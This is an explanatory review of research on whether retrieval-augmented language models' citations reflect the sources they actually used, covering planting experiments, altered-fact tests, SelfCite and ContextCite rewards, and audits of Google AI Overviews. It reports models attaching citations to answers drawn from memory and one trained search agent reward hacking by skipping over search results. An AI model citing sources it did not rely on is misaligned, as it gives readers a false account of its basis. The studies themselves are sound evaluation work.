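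Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, separated the use of a source from support. Let $A$ be the set of passages given to the model, $s$ a statement and $a_j$ the passage it cites. The citation is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- $a_j \in A$, so the model had the passage in its input.
- $a_j$ supports $s$.
- $a_j$ causally affected $s$.

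In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin" and cites two documents. Document 1 says that Berlin is the capital, while document 2 says only that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model could have arrived at these citations in different ways:

| What the model did | Supported | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Took the answer from document 1 and cited it | Yes | Yes |
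| Knew the answer and cited document 1 because it agrees | Yes | No |
| Knew the answer and cited document 2 because it contains the word "Berlin" | No | No |

The last two rows are both post-rationalisation. A reader can catch the problem with the citation to document 2 by opening the document, but nothing in the answer distinguishes the first two rows.

The causal condition is hard to test directly. Removing document 1 wouldn't show whether the model had used it, because a model that knows the capital of Germany would still answer "Berlin", even if it had relied on the document before. Wallat and colleagues instead suggest two checks that any faithful citation should pass, though an unfaithful one could pass them too. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should change its statement or arrive at it in another way. If someone adds an irrelevant document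 and the answer stays the same, the citations should also stay the same.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues built an experiment on the second check:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a few words from a cited statement and add them to the end of a passage that the model didn't cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
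4. If the model repeats the statement and now cites the altered passage for it, the researchers count this as post-rationalisation.

They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers. The longer published version, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), gives an example. When asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model named Carl Weathers and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model cited that passage too.

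The results cover questions from Natural Questions for which the original statement reappeared in the second answer:

| Where the researchers planted the words | Answers | Cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage, found for another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A relevant passage that the model hadn't cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage that the model had cited for another statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

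Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. The 57% is the share of altered passages that the model cited, and the researchers had set up those passages to attract a citation. The experiment didn't measure what share of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

### The missing control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, pointed out that the original experiment had no control. A model might have cited the altered passage even without the planted words. To find the effect of planting, one has to subtract that rate:

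$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{not planted}).$$

They repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. They planted each sentence's longest four-word sequence, measured in characters. They then found the most similar sentence in the new answer and checked which passage it cited.

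In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the control rate must be zero. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model gives the same answer to the same input because it always chose the most probable next token. The researchers had picked each of these passages because the original answer didn't cite it.

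For passages cited elsewhere in the answer, the control rate depends on what counts as a citation. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate is 100%, because the researchers chose passages the model had already cited. On Natural Questions, the model cited the passage in all 69 cases without planting and in 58 (84%) with it. Planting therefore made citations of the passage less common, and the 84% does not show widespread post-rationalisation. If only a citation on the matching sentence counts, the control rate is almost zero, and planting raises it by 10.6 to 19.7 percentage points across four datasets.

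The researchers ran a new experiment for random passages because they had replaced a whole passage as well as adding words. When they replaced the passage without planting words, the models cited the replacement in 17 of 7,625 cases (0.2%).

The older figures of 57% and 12% therefore still largely hold after the control. Wallat and colleagues describe counting citations for the selected statement, so the control rate should be close to zero for their 55% too. The 55% would be meaningless if they had counted citations anywhere in the answer.

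Their decision to discard answers in which the original statement didn't reappear had a larger effect. The 273 citations behind the 57% came from 702 attempts, so the rate would be 39% if all attempts counted and none of the discarded answers had followed the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan kept every case. They found that the four chosen words reappeared in 60–74% of answers even with nothing planted, so the words' reappearance doesn't show that planting worked.

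For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Khan and Bhuyan report these rates:

| Dataset | Relevant uncited passage | 95% interval | Random passage, after subtracting the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8 | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0 | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2 | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9 | 2.1% |

The first three datasets use Wikipedia, while RAGTruth uses other web pages and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't say which difference explains RAGTruth's low rate, but because the rates differ across datasets, a figure from one dataset doesn't describe a model in general.

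The control doesn't explain the gap between 14.0% and 57%, because it subtracts nothing from either figure. The models differ, and so does the treatment of answers that changed. The citation format probably matters too. Command R+ cited about three passages per statement, so it could add the altered passage to the ones it already cited. Under a limit of one citation, the altered passage has to replace the original to be cited.

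### Search agents trained to find the right answer

Khan and Bhuyan mainly wanted to know whether training a model to answer correctly also makes its citations more faithful. They tested Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that learned through reinforcement learning to search several times before answering. Training rewarded all three for final answers that matched a reference answer, and also rewarded R-Search for steps in its search. It didn't reward any of them for citing the right passage.

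All three agents started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so Khan and Bhuyan could compare each one with that base model. The table shows the change in percentage points for relevant uncited passages. A negative number would mean that the agent followed the planted words less often than the base model did.

| Agent | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | −1.2 | +4.3 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
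| ReSearch | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| R-Search | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

No agent clearly improved. The only statistically significant change was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's rate rose from 2.9% to 5.9%. The increase was smaller and no longer significant when Khan and Bhuyan planted words in random passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer, so the evidence that R-Search got worse is weak.

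The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. That is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID, so the study would probably have detected the change if training had halved the rate there, but it could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, although the agents had learned to run their own searches. This keeps the evidence equal but puts the agents in an unfamiliar situation. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model, so their results cover somewhat different questions. The study also used only one base model and one prompt.

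There was also no model fine-tuned on the same data without reinforcement learning, so if R-Search did get worse, the cause could be the reinforcement learning or further training on search data.

### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another explanation for their results. Their prompt told the model to answer using only the passages, and after planting, the altered passage contains the words of the answer, so the model might cite it simply to follow the prompt. They didn't read a sample of cases to see how often this explanation fits.

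The explanation that the model was following the prompt fits some cases better than others. The cartoon summary mentions the Joker just before the planted words "Heath Ledger plays the", so a careless reader might take the summary as evidence. But it doesn't mention *The Dark Knight*, and the article that does was still available. Following the prompt doesn't explain why the model would prefer the worse source.

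Wallat and colleagues checked whether the altered passages contained enough information to answer the question. They took the 273 cases in which Command R+ had cited a relevant passage with planted words, and gave the model that passage alone. It reproduced the statement in 57 cases (21%), compared with 111 (41%) when given the passages it originally cited. The altered passages were therefore usually poor evidence. However, the test is noisy, because the model reproduced the statement less than half the time even with the original sources.

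The test shows that models often choose citations by matching words, but not that the answers came from memory. The model could have taken Heath Ledger's role from the right article and then attached the wrong number. In the Berlin example, the test catches citations like the one to document 2, which a careful reader would reject anyway, and gives only indirect evidence about correct citations to document 1. A model could also answer from memory, choose its supporting passage carefully and pass the test. The rates therefore can't be used to estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful, or even to set an upper or lower limit.

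### Changing the facts in the passages

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly whether answers come from memory. They found a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. If every mention of 1932 in the Kelda Bridge passages became 1957, a model that relied on them would say the bridge opened in 1957, while a model that relied on memory would still say 1932.

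On ASQA, the share of answers from memory rose with size among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 1.2% with 0.5 billion parameters to 8.2% with 7 billion and 13.3% with 14 billion. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 15.7%. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89–100% of the claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. These citations were wrong because the passages no longer contained the original number.

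The rates depend on how much the number changes. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 4.6% of answers came from memory when Abbas and colleagues moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model might reject an absurd date even if it would have relied on the original passage. The largest Qwen2.5 model detected many of the changes. In about a quarter of all cases, its answer included both the number from the passage and the one from memory, with a note that the source seemed wrong.

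The 7-billion-parameter model could give 220 of the original answers without any passages, but it followed the altered passage for 191 of them. This counts against assuming that a model post-rationalises whenever it already knows the answer.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify which claims came from the model's memory without having to change the passages and ask again. Entailment models did no better than chance. This is partly because the models were weak, since the altered passages in this test contradicted the claims and a good one should have detected that. In ordinary use, even a good entailment model couldn't identify a claim from memory when the passage agrees with it, because the passage does support the claim. Measuring how much less likely a statement becomes without a passage, the idea behind ContextCite and SelfCite, worked only slightly better. Removing one passage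 at a time gave scores of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Experiments on a model's internal activations also suggest that citing can be separate from answering. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a relevant or an irrelevant document. They copied activations from one run to the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to start a citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

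When van Dort and Heuss amplified the components involved, the model added over 90% of the citations it had left out, and its answers hardly changed. This fits the idea that the model decides whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer. But they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they couldn't show that the two processes are separate. They also studied only one model, mostly with a single document at a time.

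### Does this matter if the source supports the statement?

One answer is that it doesn't matter whether the model used the source. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that corroborate an output from sources that contributed to it. By the latter they mainly mean training data, but the distinction also applies to retrieved passages. Whether a passage corroborates a statement doesn't depend on who wrote the statement or how. People often remember a fact and look up a reference afterwards, and the reference supports the fact just as well. A reader who opens passage 1 and finds that the Kelda Bridge opened in 1932 can confirm the date without knowing how the model produced it.

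Whether the model used the source also matters because readers don't always open it, and can't always judge it when they do. Wallat and colleagues give law and medicine as examples, where the documents are complex and a mistake can have serious consequences. Readers there may trust an answer because it seems to come from a reliable document. If it actually came from the model's memory, the document's reliability is little evidence of how the model reached its answer. Corroboration also can't explain why a model said something, as Worledge and colleagues note, so it is of little help to a developer trying to correct a mistake.

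If an independent passage agrees with an answer the model gave from memory, that could be a reason for more confidence in the answer, but not if the model looked only for a passage that agreed and ignored the others.

How much faithfulness matters therefore depends on how the answer is used. For a reader who checks every citation and wants to confirm one fact, it is enough that the cited source supports the claim. Faithfulness matters more when the sources contain something the model didn't learn in training or learned incorrectly, such as a new law or a corrected date. A model that answers from memory will then give the old information, as in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, and may still attach a citation.

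Wallat and colleagues propose that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or name "model memory" as the source. This conflicts with ALCE's citation recall, which gives an uncited statement a score of 0. Training a model on that measure would encourage it to find a citation for everything it says.

### Rewarding faithful reasoning

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, trained search agents with rewards for faithful reasoning. Their method, VERITAS, applies to agents that write out their thoughts, search, read the results and think again before answering. They distinguish three kinds of faithfulness:

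- The search follows from the thoughts before it.
- The thoughts after a search use what it found.
- The final answer follows from the last thoughts.

Search-R1 already did well on the first kind, so Xu and colleagues rewarded only the other two, alongside correct answers:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{information}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{conclusion}}.$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{information}}$ measures whether the thoughts use the search results, and $R_{\text{conclusion}}$ measures whether the answer appears in the last thoughts. If each score is between 0 and 1, a wrong answer with perfectly faithful reasoning gets at most 0.07. Higher weights made the answers worse.

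A reward model provides $R_{\text{information}}$. Xu and colleagues trained it on 24,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 100 other examples, it agreed with a human annotator 91% of the time.

The agent was rewarded only for correct answers during the first pass through the data, and the faithfulness rewards then increased gradually over half a pass. The table gives averages over seven sets of questions. The last two rows use the rewards for correct answers and for using search results, which gave the most accurate agent.

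| Training | Correct answers | Thoughts that use the search results |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Search-R1 with a reward for correct format | 43.6% | 36.3% |
| VERITAS, rewards from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| VERITAS, delayed rewards | 44.7% | 69.7% |

An agent trained with an early format reward answered at least as accurately as Search-R1, but its reasoning became much less faithful. After a search, it often went straight on to the next one without discussing the results. Xu and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking. Delaying the reward led to slightly more correct answers but made the agent's reasoning somewhat less faithful.

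The gain in faithfulness may be smaller than it looks, because the reward model that trained the agent also scored it. VERITAS compares texts, much as a support checker does, so an agent could summarise its search results accurately, take the answer from memory and still earn the full reward. The method doesn't involve citations, so the results don't show whether more faithful reasoning leads to more faithful citations.

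Khan and Bhuyan propose rewarding citations directly by making the planting test part of training. After the model writes an answer, a program would plant a few of its words in an uncited passage, run the model again and lower the reward if the citation moved. This needs a second answer each time but no judge model. They haven't trained a model this way. In their test the planted words always come at the end of a passage, so a model trained on it might just learn to ignore the ends of passages. Planting the words in varying places would make that shortcut harder to learn.

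## Rewarding citations the answer depends on

One way to test whether a statement depends on a passage is to delete the passage and measure how likely the model is to still write the statement. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test as a training signal. The model that writes the answer also scores the citations, so the method needs no human labels or separate judge.

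### The two scores

Let $r$ be a statement, $C$ all the sentences of the source text and $E$ the sentences that $r$ cites. The model computes the log-probability of $r$ with different parts of the text in its input. The question and the earlier part of the answer always stay there. The necessity score is the drop when $E$ is removed:

$$\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

The sufficiency score measures how well the probability holds up when only $E$ remains:

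$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C).$$

The reward is their sum. The term $\log p(r \mid C)$ appears once with each sign and cancels:

$$R(E) = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E).$$

Suppose "It opened in 1932" has a log-probability of −10 with all the text, −25 without passage 1, and −12 with passage 1 alone. The necessity score is 15, the sufficiency score is −2, and the reward is 13. Passage 2 is about the market boats. If the statement has a log-probability of −26 with passage 2 alone and −10 without it, the reward for citing passage 2 is −16.

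The formula doesn't penalise unnecessary citations. If the answer cites every passage, $E$ is the whole text, and removing it leaves the model with no text. If the statement's log-probability is then −26, the reward is −10 − (−26) = 16, which is higher than the 13 for the one correct citation. Chuang and colleagues therefore had to limit the length of citations in other ways.

### Selection and training

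The starting model is LongCite-8B, the Llama-3.1-8B model trained on the LongCite data. For each statement, it samples ten candidate citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. Many samples are duplicates, so on average it chooses among only 4.8 different candidates. Candidates that cite more than 384 tokens are ineligible unless they cite a single sentence.

In one example, a statement in a summary of a government report drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model first cited 303, 305 and 306, which received a reward of 0.547. Selection replaced this citation with the correct one, which received 0.578.

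Sampling ten citations for every statement is slow, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to write the better citations directly. They had it answer about 2,000 questions from the LongCite data, without using the reference answers. Each preference pair contained the same answer twice, with the selected citations in the chosen version and the model's original citations in the rejected one. They trained on these pairs with SimPO, a variant of DPO that compares the average log-probability per token. SimPO needs no reference model, so it saves memory, which matters with inputs of up to 25,600 tokens.

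The selected citations tend to be slightly longer than the originals, so the model could learn just to cite more. To prevent this, a program equalises the number of cited sentences in each pair. It adds random nearby sentences to the rejected answer's citations if they contain fewer sentences than the chosen answer's, and removes some if they contain more. For example, if the chosen citation is [3][4] and the rejected one is [3], the program might pad the rejected one to [3][2].

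### Results on LongBench-Cite

LongBench-Cite, the benchmark published with LongCite, consists of questions and summarising tasks on long documents in English and Chinese. Wang and colleagues report that the average document length in its English datasets ranges from 4,600 to 17,500 words. GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement.

| Model | Citation F1 | Tokens per citation |
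|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.6 | 220 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| With selection | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| With training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| With training and selection | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| Claude Citations, Anthropic's service in early 2025 | 81.3 | 88.8 |

Training improved the citations about as much as selection did, without the extra sampling. The difference between 77.5 and 77.9 is too small to matter, since LongCite-8B's score varied by 1.8 points between its developers' test (72.0) and this one (73.8). The total gain of 5.3 points is harder to attribute to chance.

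The reward comes from the model's own probabilities, while GPT-4o gives the test score, so the model can't have improved its score by learning GPT-4o's mistakes during training. But GPT-4o checks only whether the cited sentences support the answer. The results show that dependence is a useful guide to finding supporting sentences, but Chuang and colleagues did not test whether the citations became more faithful.

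### What happens without length balancing

Chuang and colleagues compared versions of the method on HotpotQA, a part of the benchmark whose questions need evidence from several documents. The citation lengths for the selection methods are averages over the whole benchmark.

| Version | Recall | Precision | F1 | Tokens per citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 60.8 | 77.9 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
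| Selecting the longest citation | 66.5 | 73.6 | 65.1 | 139.8 |
| Selecting by necessity only | 65.6 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Selecting by sufficiency only | 66.2 | 78.1 | 67.0 | 93.4 |
| Selecting by both | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| Training without length balancing | 64.4 | 62.9 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| Training with length balancing | 69.4 | 82.3 | 71.5 | 105.7 |

Without length balancing, training made the model's citations almost twice as long and lowered their precision by 15 points. With balancing, training raised precision. Equal lengths may not fully explain the difference, because balancing also pads the rejected answers with irrelevant sentences, which gives the model many examples of citations to avoid.

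Balancing reduces the drift towards longer citations but doesn't stop it. With 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195 tokens and F1 fell to 64.4, about where it began. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the model changes too much because SimPO has no reference model to limit the change. Three shorter rounds of training, each with 2,000 new questions answered by the latest model, kept improving the citations, though most of the gain came in the first round.

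Comparing the selected answers with rejected ones also helped. SimPO, which makes this comparison, gave an F1 of 71.5, compared with 68.4 for supervised fine-tuning on the selected answers alone. When Chuang and colleagues instead made the rejected answers by shifting citations at random by 3 to 10 sentences, F1 dropped to 41.6, probably because the model rarely makes that kind of mistake. Random changes don't always fail, however, since the A3 method also used them and improved citations.

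### ContextCite

SelfCite grew out of *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which estimates how much each sentence of the source text affects a statement. ContextCite doesn't need the model to propose citations. The obvious way to make these estimates is to remove one sentence at a time, but that takes one run of the model per sentence, plus one with the full text (*AttriBoT*, 2024).

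ContextCite instead removes many sentences at once, at random, and works out afterwards which ones mattered:

1. Keep or remove each sentence with equal probability, and record the choice as $v_j = 1$ or $v_j = 0$ for sentence $j$.
2. Measure the probability $f(v)$ that the model gives to the original statement with the remaining text.
3. Repeat this 32 to 256 times with new random choices.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the results:

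$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_j w_j v_j.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the estimated effect of sentence $j$. LASSO fits the weights by minimising the squared error plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_j |w_j|$, which sets most weights to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Chuang and colleagues converted the weights into citations by keeping the sentences with high weights and merging neighbouring ones. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this gave a citation F1 of 64.3 on LongBench-Cite with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256. SelfCite's selection needs two runs per candidate, so at most 20 per statement, and the trained model needs none. But ContextCite can reuse its runs for every statement in an answer, because each run gives the probabilities of all the statements. For an answer with 13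 statements and ten different candidates for each, SelfCite's selection would take 260 runs, slightly more than ContextCite's 256.

The gap between 68.9 and 77.5 is weak evidence about which way of removing text is better, because LongCite-8B already scored 73.8 before any selection, thanks to training data labelled by a much stronger model, whereas ContextCite worked with a model that had no such training. In a fairer test, Chuang and colleagues used ContextCite to label 11,000 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers and fine-tuned the model on them, which gave an F1 of 65.7. SelfCite's training and selection then raised the F1 to 71.5, without any outside labels. Answer correctness fell from 71.7 to 64.6 in the fine-tuning stage, which Chuang and colleagues think happened because they left out general instruction data.

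Citation F1 also doesn't measure what ContextCite is designed to find, which is the passages that led a model to write a statement. If a model misreads "a long bridge for its time" and writes that the bridge was the longest in the country, ContextCite should point to passage 5, the source of the error. That citation helps a reader trace the mistake, but GPT-4o would mark it as wrong. SelfCite would also give a high reward for citing passage 5 if removing the passage made the exaggeration much less likely, even though the passage doesn't support the claim.

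Estimates that take less compute could make such rewards more practical for training. *AttriBoT* approximates the effect of removing each source. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a single predictor of these effects from the model's attention (how strongly it weighs each part of its input), so new examples need few or no extra runs.

### When two passages say the same thing

Suppose a sixth passage also says that the Kelda Bridge opened in June 1932. Removing passage 1 now changes little, because the model can still read the date in passage 6. With invented values, the rewards could be:

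| Cited passages | Log-probability with these alone | Log-probability without these | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −12 | −11 | −1 |
| 1 and 6 | −11 | −25 | 14 |
| 2 | −26 | −10 | −16 |

Citing only passage 1 is correct, but the reward for it falls from 13 to −1 when a copy of the passage exists. This is still more than the reward for citing the irrelevant passage 2, because the sufficiency score doesn't depend on whether there is a copy. Citing both copies earns the most, so the reward encourages the model to cite every passage that repeats a fact, even though a reader needs only one.

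Such copies are common. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined two sets of questions about long documents with charts and tables. For 19.5% of questions in one set and 28.1% in the other, a source outside the reference evidence also established a required fact. Financial reports, which often repeat the same figures, had the most copies.

Yuan and colleagues then covered the evidence for facts that appeared more than once. Across four models, 41–56% of the correct answers survived when they covered only the reference location but failed when they covered every copy. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 correct answers, and they made sure that a copy was always present, so these figures don't apply to ordinary questions. Copies caused the same difficulty for ContextCite, which gave the reference passage about a third of the score it gave without copies and split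 the rest among the copies.

A possible remedy is to find all the copies and remove them together. Yuan and colleagues had a model do this, which achieved 78% of the effect of covering every copy annotators had marked. In the bridge example, removing passages 1 and 6 when the answer cites only passage 1 would restore the reward to −12 − (−25) = 13. This would show that the statement depends on the fact, but not which copy the model read.

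### When the model already knows the fact

If the model learned the opening date in training, the statement stays likely whichever passages are removed. Suppose its log-probability is −10 with all the text, −12 without passage 1 and −11 with passage 1 alone. The reward for citing passage 1 is then 1. If the log-probability is −12 with passage 2 alone and −10 without it, the reward for citing passage 2 is −2. The right citation still gets the higher reward, but by 3 points instead of the earlier 29, so small differences in wording can more easily change which citation ranks first.

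Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested this by fine-tuning three models on cybersecurity texts to teach them the facts. They gave the models questions with six extracts, three of which came from those texts. Four attribution methods, including ContextCite, ranked the extracts before and after fine-tuning. The similarity of the two rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. Two random orderings of six extracts would average about 0.3, so the rankings changed a great deal. Fine-tuning also changes a model in other ways, which may account for some of the change in rankings.

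Scores from the three methods that rely on the probability of the answer also tended to fall once the model had learned the material. None of the four methods could distinguish extracts the model had already seen from those it hadn't. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Trinh and colleagues name SelfCite's reward as a case where such scores could mislead, although they didn't test that reward.

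In their experiment with altered numbers, Abbas and colleagues tested whether SelfCite's two scores could detect claims a model made from memory. Necessity averaged 0.59 and sufficiency 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. ContextCite, which they ran on one model, scored 0.51. They explain that deleting a passage removes support for a number without supplying a different one, so the model can still rely on memory or another passage.

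A simpler comparison did better, averaging 0.79 with only two runs. Abbas and colleagues removed all the passages and measured how much the model's prediction of the number itself changed. Even so, when they used this measure to flag claims made from memory, at most 45% of the flagged claims actually came from memory. The measure mainly detects whether the model can produce the number without the passages, rather than whether it used them.

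An earlier sentence in the answer can have the same effect as memory. SelfCite leaves the earlier part of the answer in the input, so if that part already gives the opening date, a later sentence that repeats the date stays likely even without any source.

### A better label on the same answer

SelfCite chooses citations only after the model has written the statement, so selection changes only the cited sentence numbers. In training, the chosen and rejected answers contain the same statements, and the model mainly learns what to cite. As a result, the correctness of LongCite-8B's answers hardly changed, going from 69.6 to 69.8.

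A model that recalls the year 1932 from memory will therefore probably keep doing so. It learns to cite the passage that makes "1932" most likely, usually one that states the date, but the citation is still a post-rationalisation.

The size of the reward contains some information about dependence, but SelfCite uses only the order of the candidates, so it gives a citation whether the best reward is 13 or 1. One could leave out the citation when even the best reward is low, as Wallat and colleagues recommend for answers from memory. But a low reward can also mean that the text contains a copy, and the results from Abbas and colleagues suggest that many of these decisions would be wrong.

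### Later methods

Two methods from 2026 also use the idea of sufficiency, but apply it before the model answers. *REFACT* has models cite facts while they reason, and rewards them if the cited content is enough to answer the question. Rewarding citations only for leading back to a source had mixed effects, but adding the sufficiency reward gave the best average results for both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Because the citations come before the answer, this reward can affect how the model reaches it.

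*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) applies a similar test to search agents. It scores a set of documents $D$ by the average log-probability per token of the reference answer $y^*$, which has $L$ tokens:

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \log p(y^*_\ell \mid x, D, y^*_{<\ell}).$$

The model computing this score is given only the question $x$ and the documents. If it were also given the agent's reasoning, the agent could raise its score by hinting at possible answers in that reasoning, even when its search had found nothing. SelfCite keeps the earlier answer in the input, which could allow a similar exploit. Unlike SelfCite, this method needs a reference answer for each question.

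Unlike either score, *DeFacto* (2025) removes the evidence to see whether the answer changes, for questions about images. It hides the part of the image that contains the evidence and rewards the model for replying "Unknown". It penalises a guess, and penalises the correct answer even more, because the model could not have seen it in the image. This trains the model to base the answer itself on the evidence. The equivalent for the bridge would be to remove every passage that gives the opening date and penalise the model for still answering "1932".

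## How citations hold up in products and what readers do with them

Most of the training experiments used fixed collections of documents, but commercial products search the live web, where pages change, disappear or block automated access. Outsiders usually can't see how a product chose its citations, so researchers collect its answers and compare the statements with the cited pages.

### Google's AI Overviews

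Google places AI Overviews, short written answers with links to sources, above its ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that about one in nine factual claims in these overviews lacked support from the cited pages. The figure was in the news in November 2026.

Researchers ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026, which produced 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with every page its overview cited. For 7.0% of the claims, no cited page contained the information. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other. These unsupported claims were concentrated in some overviews. About 42% of overviews had none, whereas only about 22% would have had none if each of their roughly 13 claims had an independent 11% chance of being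 unsupported.

The true rate could be lower, because the researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed before the researchers saved them, so correct forecasts counted as errors.

The rate of unsupported claims could also be higher than 11.0%. The method counts a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supports it, so it doesn't detect citations attached to the wrong claim. It also accepts claims that the sources support only loosely, such as an end time for the 2026 Oscars based on a page about the 2025 ceremony. Counting all these loosely supported claims as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%.

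Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found far less support in September 2026. They submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations with physicians' grading criteria. They used HallOumi, a small claim-checking model, to check 12,175 statements against the pages cited for them, and it rated 47.1% as supported. HallOumi was too strict on 100 statements that people also checked. Correcting for this raises the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages recommended. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation.

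Oumi, the developer of HallOumi, tested Google's AI Overviews on 1,609 factual questions with known answers. 91% of the overviews were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37% with Google's Gemini 2 model to 56% with Gemini 3. According to Search Engine Land, Google disputed the analysis, saying the benchmark was flawed and didn't reflect what people search for.

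| Audit | Questions | Rule for support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | Any page cited in the overview supports the claim | 89.0% of claims |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Long health questions | A page cited for the statement supports it | 47.1% of cited statements, or 56.7% after correction |
| Oumi | Factual questions with known answers | The cited pages support every claim in the overview | 39% of overviews, which also had to be correct |

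Question topic doesn't explain the gap between the first two results. Xu and colleagues found health claims better supported than any others (94.8%), though they had only 74 health overviews. Question difficulty probably explains little of the gap either, because support in the health audit fell only from 52.2% on the simplest questions to 46.3% on the most complex. The stricter rule and the stricter judge may matter more, but the audits differ in too many ways to measure each effect.

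Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the physicians' criteria. Better-supported overviews were no more accurate or complete (a correlation of 0.01), and overviews without any sources scored about as well as those with them. The model may be answering from memory and finding citations afterwards, but the audit can't test this. The result is less surprising given that 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost were for missing content, which can't be detected by checking the statements an answer contains.

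### The Tow Center's test of search engines

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested a different task. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from a news article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. They used ten articles from each of 20 publishers, for 1,600 queries in all.

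Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. The task was easy for an ordinary search engine, since the researchers had chosen excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. The tools' answers also rarely indicated uncertainty. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, but only 15 of its answers indicated any doubt.

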